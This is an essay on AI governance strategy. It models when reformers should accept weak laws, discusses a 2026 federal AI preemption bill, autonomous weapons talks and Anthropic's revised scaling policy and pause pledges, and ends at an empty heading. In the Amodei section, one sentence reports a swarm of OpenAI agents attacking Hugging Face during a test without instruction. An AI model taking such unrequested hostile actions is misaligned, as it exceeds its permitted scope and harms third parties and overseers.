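Once a reformer has a rough idea of how likely a weak law is to lead to a stronger one, she can compare accepting the weak law with holding out. Suppose there are two periods, such as two sessions of a legislature. The status quo is worth 0 in each. The feasible reform is worth F in each period it is in force, and the right reform is worth R. Only the feasible reform can pass in the first period. If she accepts it, the right reform replaces it in the second period with chance q, and otherwise the feasible reform stays. If she refuses, she gets nothing in the first period, and the right reform passes in the second with chance p. In total:

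Accepting yields F + qR + (1 − q)F

Refusing yields pR

Suppose R is 10 and q is 10%. If F is 3, accepting yields 3 + 1 + 2.7 = 6.7, so refusing is better only if p is above 67%. If F is 1, accepting yields 2.9, and refusing is better if p is above 29%. Few campaigns that turn down a decent law have a two-in-three chance of winning their ideal one in the next session, but some may have a 29% chance. Holding out is therefore easiest to defend when the offer would achieve very little.

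In the model, her choice decides whether the feasible reform passes. This assumption holds for a governor or a senator with the deciding vote, and roughly holds for a coalition whose support a bill needs to pass. It does not hold for a small group whose opposition would not change the outcome, because that group is choosing only what to say.

### Why p alone is not enough

The two formulas can be rearranged. Refusing is better when

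(p − q)R > (2 − q)F

The left side is how much refusal improves the chance of the right reform, multiplied by what that reform is worth. The right side is roughly the good the weak reform would have done in the meantime. The difference between p and q therefore matters most, which in the last section was the difference between P(S | no W) and P(S | W).

Suppose two campaigners are considering an offer with F = 1, and both put p, the chance of getting the right reform if they refuse, at 50%. One thinks accepting would cut that chance to 10%, which makes refusing worth 5 and accepting worth 2.9, so she refuses. The other thinks accepting would cut it only to 40%, which makes accepting worth 5.6, so he accepts. They choose differently because they disagree about how much the weak law would reduce the chance of the right reform.

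People who argue for holding out often say that the right reform will soon be possible because the public is getting worried. This is a reason to think p is high, but usually q as well, since a frightened public will demand a strict law whether or not a weak one exists. To justify refusing, they also need to explain how the weak law would obstruct the right reform, for example by crowding out support or stopping the states from acting. If q is at least as high as p and F is positive, refusing is never the better choice, however good the right reform is.

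There is little evidence on the size of q, so it helps to consider the worst case, in which accepting makes the right reform impossible (q = 0). Refusing is then better if p is above 2F/R. This threshold is 60% when F is 3 and 20% when F is 1, so a reformer with a fairly good offer can often decide without knowing much about q.

### Delay, lasting harm and expiry dates

The table shows how some complications change the answer for the weaker offer.

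| Change to the example (F = 1, R = 10, q = 10%) | Refusal pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 29% |
| The first period lasts three times as long | 49% |
| Accepting also halves a 10% risk of a harm worth −50 | 54% |
| The second period matters three times as much | 22% |
| The weak reform expires after the first period, with an even chance of renewal | 25% |
| The same, but the expiry date raises q to 25% | 39% |

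Delay makes refusal worse because people go without the weak reform's protection for longer. The risk of irreversible harm also makes refusal worse, because no later law could undo the damage. In the third row, the weak reform lowers the chance of an irreversible disaster in the first period from 10% to 5%. (This assumes that F does not already include that benefit.) Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe within a year or two therefore has an extra reason to accept weak protection now, provided it lowers the risk.

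The fourth row shows the opposite case. If today's systems are fairly safe and those of the 2030s will be much more dangerous, what happens in the first period matters less, and which choice is more likely to end with the right reform matters more. Two people who agree about the law and the politics can therefore disagree about whether to accept a weak AI law because they expect the danger at different times.

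An expiry date makes a good reform worse, because the reform's benefits may lapse. The expiry date can still be worth having if it forces the legislature to reconsider the issue and so makes a stronger reform more likely.

The offer may also be worse than nothing. If F is −1, accepting yields 11q − 2. With p at 10%, accepting is better only if q is above 27%. So anyone who supports a harmful law as a stepping stone is making the strong claim that it nearly triples the chance of the right reform.

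### A federal offer with a price

In 2026 the US Congress considered giving AI developers new federal duties in exchange for limiting the states' power to regulate them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the main terms of the draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they followed it. They could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states could not regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The audits, the transparency duties and the freeze on state law would expire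 together unless Congress renewed them.

The status quo here includes the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and any laws other states would pass during the freeze. F is therefore the value of the federal duties minus the value of the state laws lost, and it can be negative even if every federal duty is an improvement.

Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) presents both sides well. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI anyone has proposed, mainly because it would let a federal agency write detailed rules. Illinois has given no agency explicit power to write such rules for its audits, so he expects auditors there to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licences of lenient ones. It could also set a minimum quality for safety plans. xAI currently complies with California's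 SB 53 by publishing a plan that Bullock describes as bare-bones.

Bullock also expects more decisions like the one on 12 June if Congress doesn't legislate. That day, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not the decision was wise, officials had to improvise it with powers that Congress had designed for other purposes, and the company had no proper way to contest it.

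Another reason to accept the Obernolte-Trahan draft was that rejecting it might not have saved the state laws. In June the White House and Senate Republicans were discussing a different trade, in which Congress would override some state AI laws in exchange for children's online safety laws (Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*). State laws might have been lost later in a deal that did nothing about frontier AI.

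### The case for refusing the June draft

The trade union federation AFL-CIO opposed the draft because it would restrict what states could do. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that restricting them would be "a generational mistake", since states had protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democrats leading their party's House commission on AI said the draft could not even be a basis for productive dialogue.

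State lawmakers had the most to lose. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, wants his state to require AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew his bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back. At a panel on 1 December, he argued that states can test approaches that Congress can learn from, and objected to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. But this division is awkward for his own bill, since safety protocols and incident reports mostly concern the risks he would leave to Congress.

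The freeze might also have covered much more than frontier safety laws. It applied to state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and Bullock thinks courts would look at what a law does rather than how it is worded. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, the freeze might have covered a state rule about chatbots for children if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

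Bullock worries even more about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a reformer values the federal duties at 4 and the state laws they would replace at 2, so that F is 2. As before, R is 10 and q is 10%. If state law would otherwise stay as it is, accepting yields 4.8, and refusal pays only if p is above 48%. Now suppose the states, if left alone, would pass new laws worth another 4 by the second period. Refusing then yields 10p + 4(1 − p), and it pays if p is above 13%. (This assumes that Congress renews the freeze. If the freeze ended on time, the loss would depend on how quickly the states caught up.)

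This seems the strongest reason for refusing the June draft, and the record partly supports it. Illinois added mandatory audits within a year of SB 53, but Colorado weakened its law over the same period. Bullock concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good, but he thinks rejecting the whole approach would be a mistake. He wants Congress to narrow the freeze, protect whistleblowers better and make companies act on what auditors find.

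### Amending the offer

The sponsors did amend the draft, splitting it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) and introducing its safety provisions on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's rewrite, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every six months | Every year, plus continuing assessment of the largest companies | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
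| State law | Three-year freeze on laws about developing AI models | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Only less protective state laws give way |
| Form | Discussion draft | Bill in committee | Outline; no full text by 29 November |

Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), explains that the July bill overrides state law only on subjects the bill itself regulates. It aims at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and leaves alone laws that protect minors. This is close to what Bullock had called a very reasonable compromise, in which federal rules replace state rules of the same kind. The office gives no end date for the limits on state law, so they may last longer than the June freeze even though they cover less. (Fiefia was still objecting to a three-year limit in December.)

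The bill is stricter than it might seem from its yearly audits, which look like a concession to industry after the June draft's six-monthly ones. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the audit to check whether a company follows its own safety plan. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. This power is the nearest equivalent so far to SB 1047's release ban, and none of the three states has enacted anything like it.

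The July bill also does fairly well at allowing stricter rules later without a new vote. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum standards for safety plans and review them every year. But the official could raise but not lower the thresholds that decide which companies the bill covers, so the rules could get stricter while applying to fewer companies.

At least one critic publicly changed their mind. In endorsements that Capitol Releases published, Nat Purser recalled having had concerns about the June draft and called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date". The July bill came seven weeks after the June draft. The simple model treats the offer as fixed, so it leaves out the option of refusing the current terms while proposing better ones. That option carries little risk when the other side has asked for comments, but it becomes risky once a vote is close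 and the offer might disappear.

### What the election changed

On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also took full control of six more state governments. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace the limit on state law with a federal minimum, so that state laws more protective than the federal act would stay in force (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

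For someone who wants strict rules, a floor removes most of the disadvantage of accepting. In the example above, accepting now yields at least 6.6, because the states can still add their laws, worth 4, and refusing is better only if p is above 43%. Some of the disadvantage may remain because of how the floor is worded. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". It isn't obvious whether a law that requires faster incident reports but keeps them secret would qualify.

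However, nobody has agreed to this offer yet. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Supporters of preemption wanted a single national standard. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the December panel that what matters is whether the country has a harmonised approach, and a floor that any state can build on does not provide one. A floor makes a bill more valuable to reformers but gives supporters of preemption much less reason to vote for it.

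Democrats probably still need Republican support, because they will be short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need and of the two-thirds majorities that could override a veto by President Trump. Schruers expected some federal movement, but neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive law within a year. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed H.R. 9925 in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

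Waiting has become less risky for people who want strict rules and riskier for people who want a single standard, because more states are likely to act in the meantime. A think tank analyst warned the second group in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). It makes sense for Trahan's allies to ask for the floor, but they should also decide now whether they would accept the July terms if Republicans refuse it. Those terms seem worth accepting, ideally with an expiry date for the limits on state law, because the states would lose only the kinds of rules that the federal government would take over. They would be a worse deal if the Commerce Department did not intend to enforce them, and Bullock notes that its secretary has been sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

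### A weak treaty with everyone or a strong one without some

Countries face a similar choice over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Supporters of strict rules can keep negotiating there and accept what the military powers will agree to, or they can write their own treaty elsewhere.

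In November 2026 they stayed. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a mandate for government experts to develop an international instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Around 100 countries had supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

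Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

In the model, F is close to 0 because the mandate restricts no weapon before 2028. Accepting is worthwhile only if q is reasonably high, and the history is discouraging. The previous review conference, in 2021, also sent the subject back to experts. Campaigners then called the forum a dead end and suggested that willing countries agree among themselves first and put pressure on the rest, which had largely worked for anti-personnel mines (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). But the 2026 mandate goes further than the 2021 one, because it requires the experts to produce an instrument.

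For a treaty outside the convention, p is fairly high, because 100 countries can sign one without anyone else's permission. R is less certain. Suppose a binding treaty with every military power is worth 10, the talks have a 10% chance of producing one, and a treaty among willing countries has an 80% chance of success. The smaller treaty is then better if it is worth more than 1.25, an eighth of the full one. A treaty that leaves out the countries most likely to build these weapons might not be worth even that. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 five members near Russia announced that they were leaving. But the mine treaty did lead most of the world to give up a weapon that many armies had used.

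Unlike passing and blocking a bill, these two options can be combined. Countries that accepted the mandate can draft their own treaty while the experts work, and threaten to open it for signature if the talks fail in 2028. This could even raise q, since the military powers might prefer a text they helped to write. The threat would be less credible if the same countries let the deadline slip again.

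### Waiting to regulate, and preparing while waiting

The model assumes that the reformer knows which reform is right. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, assume that nobody knows this yet for AI. They think AI could change society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that its capabilities and dangers are deeply uncertain, and that governments will have to oversee it somehow. Because building the capacity to do so takes years, they advise governments to avoid heavy rules for now while preparing to regulate competently later.

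They call the strategy radical because they would spend an almost unlimited amount of public money on preparation. Governments would hire more experts than they currently need, test models, help companies secure their models against theft, and protect employees who report dangers. Companies would publish some safety information and report the more sensitive details to the government in confidence. These duties are light. An abandoned federal rule, for example, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

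Another invented example shows when preparing first is better than acting now. Suppose a strict rule adopted today has an even chance of being well designed, worth 10 in each period, or badly designed, worth −5, and that nobody can change it afterwards. Over two periods, adopting it now is worth 5 on average, while waiting one period and then guessing is worth only 2.5. If the government instead uses the first period to prepare, which is worth 1 in itself, and then chooses a well-designed rule nine times out of ten, the average total is 1 + 8.5 = 9.5.

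That result depends on the government adopting the strict rule when the time comes. If it does so only with probability a, and otherwise keeps its preparations, the total is 2 + 7.5a, which is more than 5 only if a is above 40%. Experts and test results make it easier to write a good rule, but passing it still requires enough votes. The calculation also leaves out irreversible harm in the first period, which would favour acting sooner.

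Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government with more capacity to regulate will find more things to regulate. They answer that elected officials should supervise the regulators. A reformer who wants strict rules may see the same possibility as a benefit, because it means preparation raises q.

They also argue that people who prefer stricter rules should support their proposals anyway and keep campaigning for more, because measures such as a treaty banning frontier development "have no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future". This is a claim about p, but someone who fears that mild measures will crowd out strict ones also needs to know about q. Crowding out is probably less of a danger here than with a voluntary accord, since voters are unlikely to think that hiring engineers for a government office has solved the problem.

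Making a reform more adaptable may also make it less likely to pass. SB 1047, for example, had a fixed cost threshold of $100 million. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have updated the threshold far more easily than the legislature. But Winter and Bullock think the fixed figure was probably there to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them. A rule that officials could easily extend would have given them less reassurance.

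Broad preemption is the clearest example of what they want to avoid. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse a ban on state regulation or to fill the gap with its own rules. They would let Congress override conflicting state laws only after it had settled its own approach to a problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act largely does this, but it departs from their advice on emergency powers. They chose not to expand those powers because a government can abuse them. Under the bill, courts generally could not review a 45-day suspension until a final order had replaced it, so a government that wanted to punish a company could do real damage first.

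Their essay appeared in April, less than eight weeks before the administration forced Fable 5 off the market. That decision supports their warning about unprepared governments, but it also suggests that the time to prepare may be shorter than they hoped. They suggest passing rules now that take effect only when something specific happens, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability in a test. This would help because the strict rule would not depend on a second vote. The legislature would still have to agree today on the trigger and on who decides whether a model has met it, and opponents who expect that to happen soon will fight the rule as if it applied at once.

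## Acting well when others will not

A group that accepts a weak law and plans to keep pressing for a stronger one is relying on its own future conduct as well as the legislature's. If its staff and donors will move on to other issues once the weak law passes, the plan is worth less than it seems. Philosophers disagree about how much weight people should give to their own foreseeable but avoidable failures.

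### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from "Oughts, Options, and Actualism", a 1986 paper by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Nobody knows the subject better, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never finish, even though he is able to. If he declines, a less expert reviewer will write an adequate review on time.

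Suppose his review would be worth 10, the other reviewer's 6, and no review 0. Actualism is the view that people should choose according to what they would in fact do afterwards. If he accepted, he would not write the review, so on this view he should decline. Possibilism is the view that people should do their part in the best course of action open to them. His best course is to accept and write the review, so on this view he should accept.

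The main objection to possibilism is that it can recommend a choice that everyone knows will end badly. The editor will have no review, and it doesn't help that a brilliant one was possible. The result is worse when the stakes are higher, for instance if a company promises to build a safety measure, never builds it, and so discourages anyone else from trying.

Actualism seems to excuse people from duties because of their own vices. A diligent professor ought to accept the review, but a lazy one ought not to, so his laziness gets him out of work. Likewise, a company that would break any promise to pause would have no duty to make one. Jackson and Pargetter, who defend actualism, reply that Procrastinate still ought to accept *and write*, though he ought not to accept. They think these two judgements, which sound contradictory, are consistent because they are about different sets of options.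 We can still blame him for not doing both, just as Brown can still blame Adams for going to the cinema.

Other philosophers, including Douglas Portmore, consider what a person can now ensure he will do. If Procrastinate could get himself to write the review by accepting, clearing a week in his diary and asking the editor to announce its date, he ought to do all three. He should decline only if nothing he could do or resolve today would make him finish. This view seems the most useful for institutions, because they have many ways of committing themselves in advance.

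### Predicting others and predicting oneself

Actualists and possibilists agree that an agent should take other people's expected failures into account. The best course open to Procrastinate includes only his own actions, so even a possibilist will tell him to plan around an unreliable editor. Likewise, a company deciding whether to stop training can treat its rivals' refusal to stop as a fact about its situation, if it is correct in predicting that they will refuse.

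A prediction about oneself is different because the person making it can prove it wrong. When Procrastinate says he will never finish, he is partly forecasting and partly announcing that he does not intend to try. The editor can make the same forecast without evading anything. Similarly, an advocate could call the audit bill infeasible without evasion, but the reluctant legislator could not.

The distinction is less sharp for companies. Managers who make a pledge may leave before it falls due, or may answer to shareholders who never agreed to it, so predicting their own company's conduct is a little like predicting a stranger's. Rivals' conduct also depends partly on what the company does. If it stops, it might persuade others to stop too, or it might lose its customers to them. The company needs to know what its rivals would do if it stopped, and their current conduct is only a rough guide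 to that.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, and the company would have to pause if the safeguards were late.

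Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It kept its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic had also promised security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and this is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic began from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

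In return, the company promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but non-binding goals. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the company has to explain in them why it decided to go ahead.

### The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the first half of the case for the change. The second half comes mainly from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. Put together, the argument runs:

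1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one careful developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.
3. So a lone pause could leave the world less safe.
4. A rigid pledge to pause distorts the judgement of the people who decide whether a model has triggered it.
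5. So a company should not bind itself in advance to pause alone.

The first premise is plainly true, but it does not make one company's share of the danger negligible. Suppose a careful developer's models carry a 2% risk of catastrophe over some period, each of two rivals' models carries a 5% risk, and the three risks are independent. The total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95², or 11.6%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 9.8%. Stopping increases the total risk only if it raises each rival's risk from 5% to more than about 6%, perhaps because the rivals no longer have safety research to copy or because they hurry to win new customers.

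That is a small rise, so the second premise could easily be right. But if the careful developer's own models also carry a 5% risk, each rival's risk would have to rise above 7.4% for the pause to do harm. The argument for carrying on is therefore weakest when a company's own models are most dangerous, which is the situation the old pledge was meant to cover.

The second premise is also a forecast. Anthropic concedes that the situation the premise describes "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, repeats the concession. This forecast is respectable by the test above because it concerns other companies' conduct.

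On the fourth premise, Karnofsky reports seeing great pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that no model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because finding that one had would have obliged the company to pause. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions. He wanted the change, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account hardly flatters his employer. Another possible remedy is to let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

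If a lone pause *could* make things worse, a company should avoid pausing in the cases where it would do so. But that justifies rejecting every advance pledge only if nobody can say beforehand which cases those are. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but that these depend on the politics and the evidence at the time, and he has little confidence that anyone could write them down now.

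### Between "not shown safe" and "shown dangerous"

Karnofsky's most interesting reason is about evidence. The old policy was meant partly to warn others. When a model became dangerous, Anthropic would add safeguards or stop, and use what it had learned to persuade governments and competitors to act. This assumed that the company could convince others at about the time it became worried itself.

Announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that a model would help a real attacker in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of this question, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.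 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger, and more than nine months later Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the danger was high.

A company that stopped in this gap would have little evidence to show anyone. Karnofsky expects that people would see it as crying wolf, and that rivals would take the chance to recruit its staff and raise money. He also thinks a company is more persuasive when it proposes a slowdown while it is leading, since nobody can say it is asking only because it is behind.

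This is a good argument about whether a pause would persuade people, but the old pledge had another purpose. It put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulation does, so that doubt about a model's safety was enough to hold it back. On that view, precaution is meant for models that have been shown to be neither safe nor dangerous. Karnofsky does not reject this principle, and the regulation he would like for the whole industry has much in common with the rules for drugs. But he thinks one company gains too little by accepting the burden alone.

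He also thought the later targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders considered it reasonably likely that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect a model from the best-equipped states by then without slowing down drastically, possibly for years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest standard of security "currently not possible". The company did make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, and Karnofsky gives the old policy much of the credit. He concludes that a public goal motivates people most when it is ambitious but achievable. In his account, staff facing the distant targets had to choose between desperate long shots and gradual improvement, while hoping the requirements would not apply soon.

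### Reliance, excuses and costly promises

Critics of the change said that people had relied on the pledge. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on these frameworks. Employees may have relied on the pledge too, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for one responsible practice or another. The essay does not mention the pledge to pause, but it was among the best known of those practices.

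Anthropic's defenders answer that the pledge always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, such as a clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but was much broader in 2024. A footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though the company would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Anyone who read that footnote knew that the promise was conditional. But Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic gave many people the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this. Defenders can therefore use the exception to rebut the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but not the charge that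 it benefited from a misunderstanding.

A second complaint is that every company can use the same excuse. If each says it would stop but the others won't, none stops, and each can point to the others as proof. The two golfing doctors could not talk to each other, which gave them some excuse. AI companies can talk, although competition law may limit what they can agree to.

Karnofsky replies that this picture assumes companies that would all prefer a joint pause. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat any rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever anyone promised. If he is right about even one of them, the excuse is true for all the rest. But then only a law could stop that company, and Williams and Freund draw the obvious conclusion: by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation than it was. (Its five principles for legislation, published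 nine months later, go some way towards meeting this criticism.)

The last and simplest complaint is that a promise binds no one if it lapses when keeping it becomes a burden, because people make promises so that others can count on them in those cases.

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic did not drop the pledge just as it came due. He had pushed for the revision for about a year, did not think the company's current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and wanted to avoid a hurried retreat later. He also argues that the policy did not have to be unbreakable to be valuable, because much of its force inside the company came from the embarrassment of missing a public goal, which a Roadmap can also produce.

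Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing three options. Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, in which case it believes it would lose its influence over safety. It could keep the pledge and later use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and add other measures. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow.

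Williams and Freund work outside the company, so when they write "will not follow in practice," they are making a forecast, and they say they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic made the same claim, it would be reasoning like Procrastinate, citing its own expected failure as a reason not to promise. Anthropic avoids this in its official argument, which is that a lone pause would be a mistake, not just that the company would fail to carry one out. That argument is better, but it depends on the second premise, for which the evidence is thin.

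The three options also leave out a smaller promise. Anthropic could have promised to pause for a short, fixed period whenever it could no longer show that a model was safe, using the time to fix what it could and tell governments what it had found. It would not lose its place in the industry by pausing for a few weeks. By the end of the year, it was doing something similar without having promised to.

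### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company that doesn't want to be the only one to stop can promise to stop when others do. Anthropic included some promises of this kind in an appendix to version 3.0. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match them, and delay until it does. Karnofsky himself expects fairly little from these promises, partly because a company can seldom tell how good its competitors' safeguards are.

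Conditional pledges can also fail because everyone is waiting. If every company promises to slow down once all the others have, they all keep their word even if nobody slows down. A single refusal also releases the rest from their promise. Suppose five companies each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing. A pledge that takes effect only when all five join has a 33% chance of doing so (0.8⁵), while one that takes effect once any four have joined has a 74% chance. The second pledge is more likely to take effect, but the four have to accept that the fifth will carry on, which is safe only if the fifth is some way behind them.

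The blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an Anthropic pledge from June 2026 that applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it one that "never has to be kept". In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offered something better designed. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. His three steps depend on progressively more people:

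| Step | Who has to agree | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | The company itself | To do it whatever others did |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries | Rival companies, and governments for some parts | To seek agreement |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's | Several states | To support it |

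The first step makes the second more credible. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have, and evaluators who can see how those rivals train their models could tell it. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards at once because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

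OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the first step within days, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Elon Musk endorsed the full plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since self-improvement happens inside the companies. The governments needed for the other steps were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

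So another company quickly followed the step that a company could take alone, but not the steps that needed agreement. This partly supports Amodei's belief in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. It also shows the limits of that belief, because working with evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even here the companies are not giving the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets.

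Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the industry should not set its own pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the race more dangerous, and points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection applies most to the second step, where a few rivals would agree on limits among themselves. It matters less if governments write the limits, as Amodei asked them to in November.

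In the November essay, Amodei also calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which are separate claims that are easy to confuse. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Only the first is about what others will do, so a pause that included China would remove that reason but not the other two. The blogger thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone relevant joined it. The same question is fair to ask anyone who says that others make a reform impossible. If they would not favour the reform even with everyone's cooperation, they do not think it is right, and other people's unwillingness is not the main obstacle.

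Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise applies whatever rivals do, but Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition had been met, and Amodei does not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

### The companies that stopped in 2026

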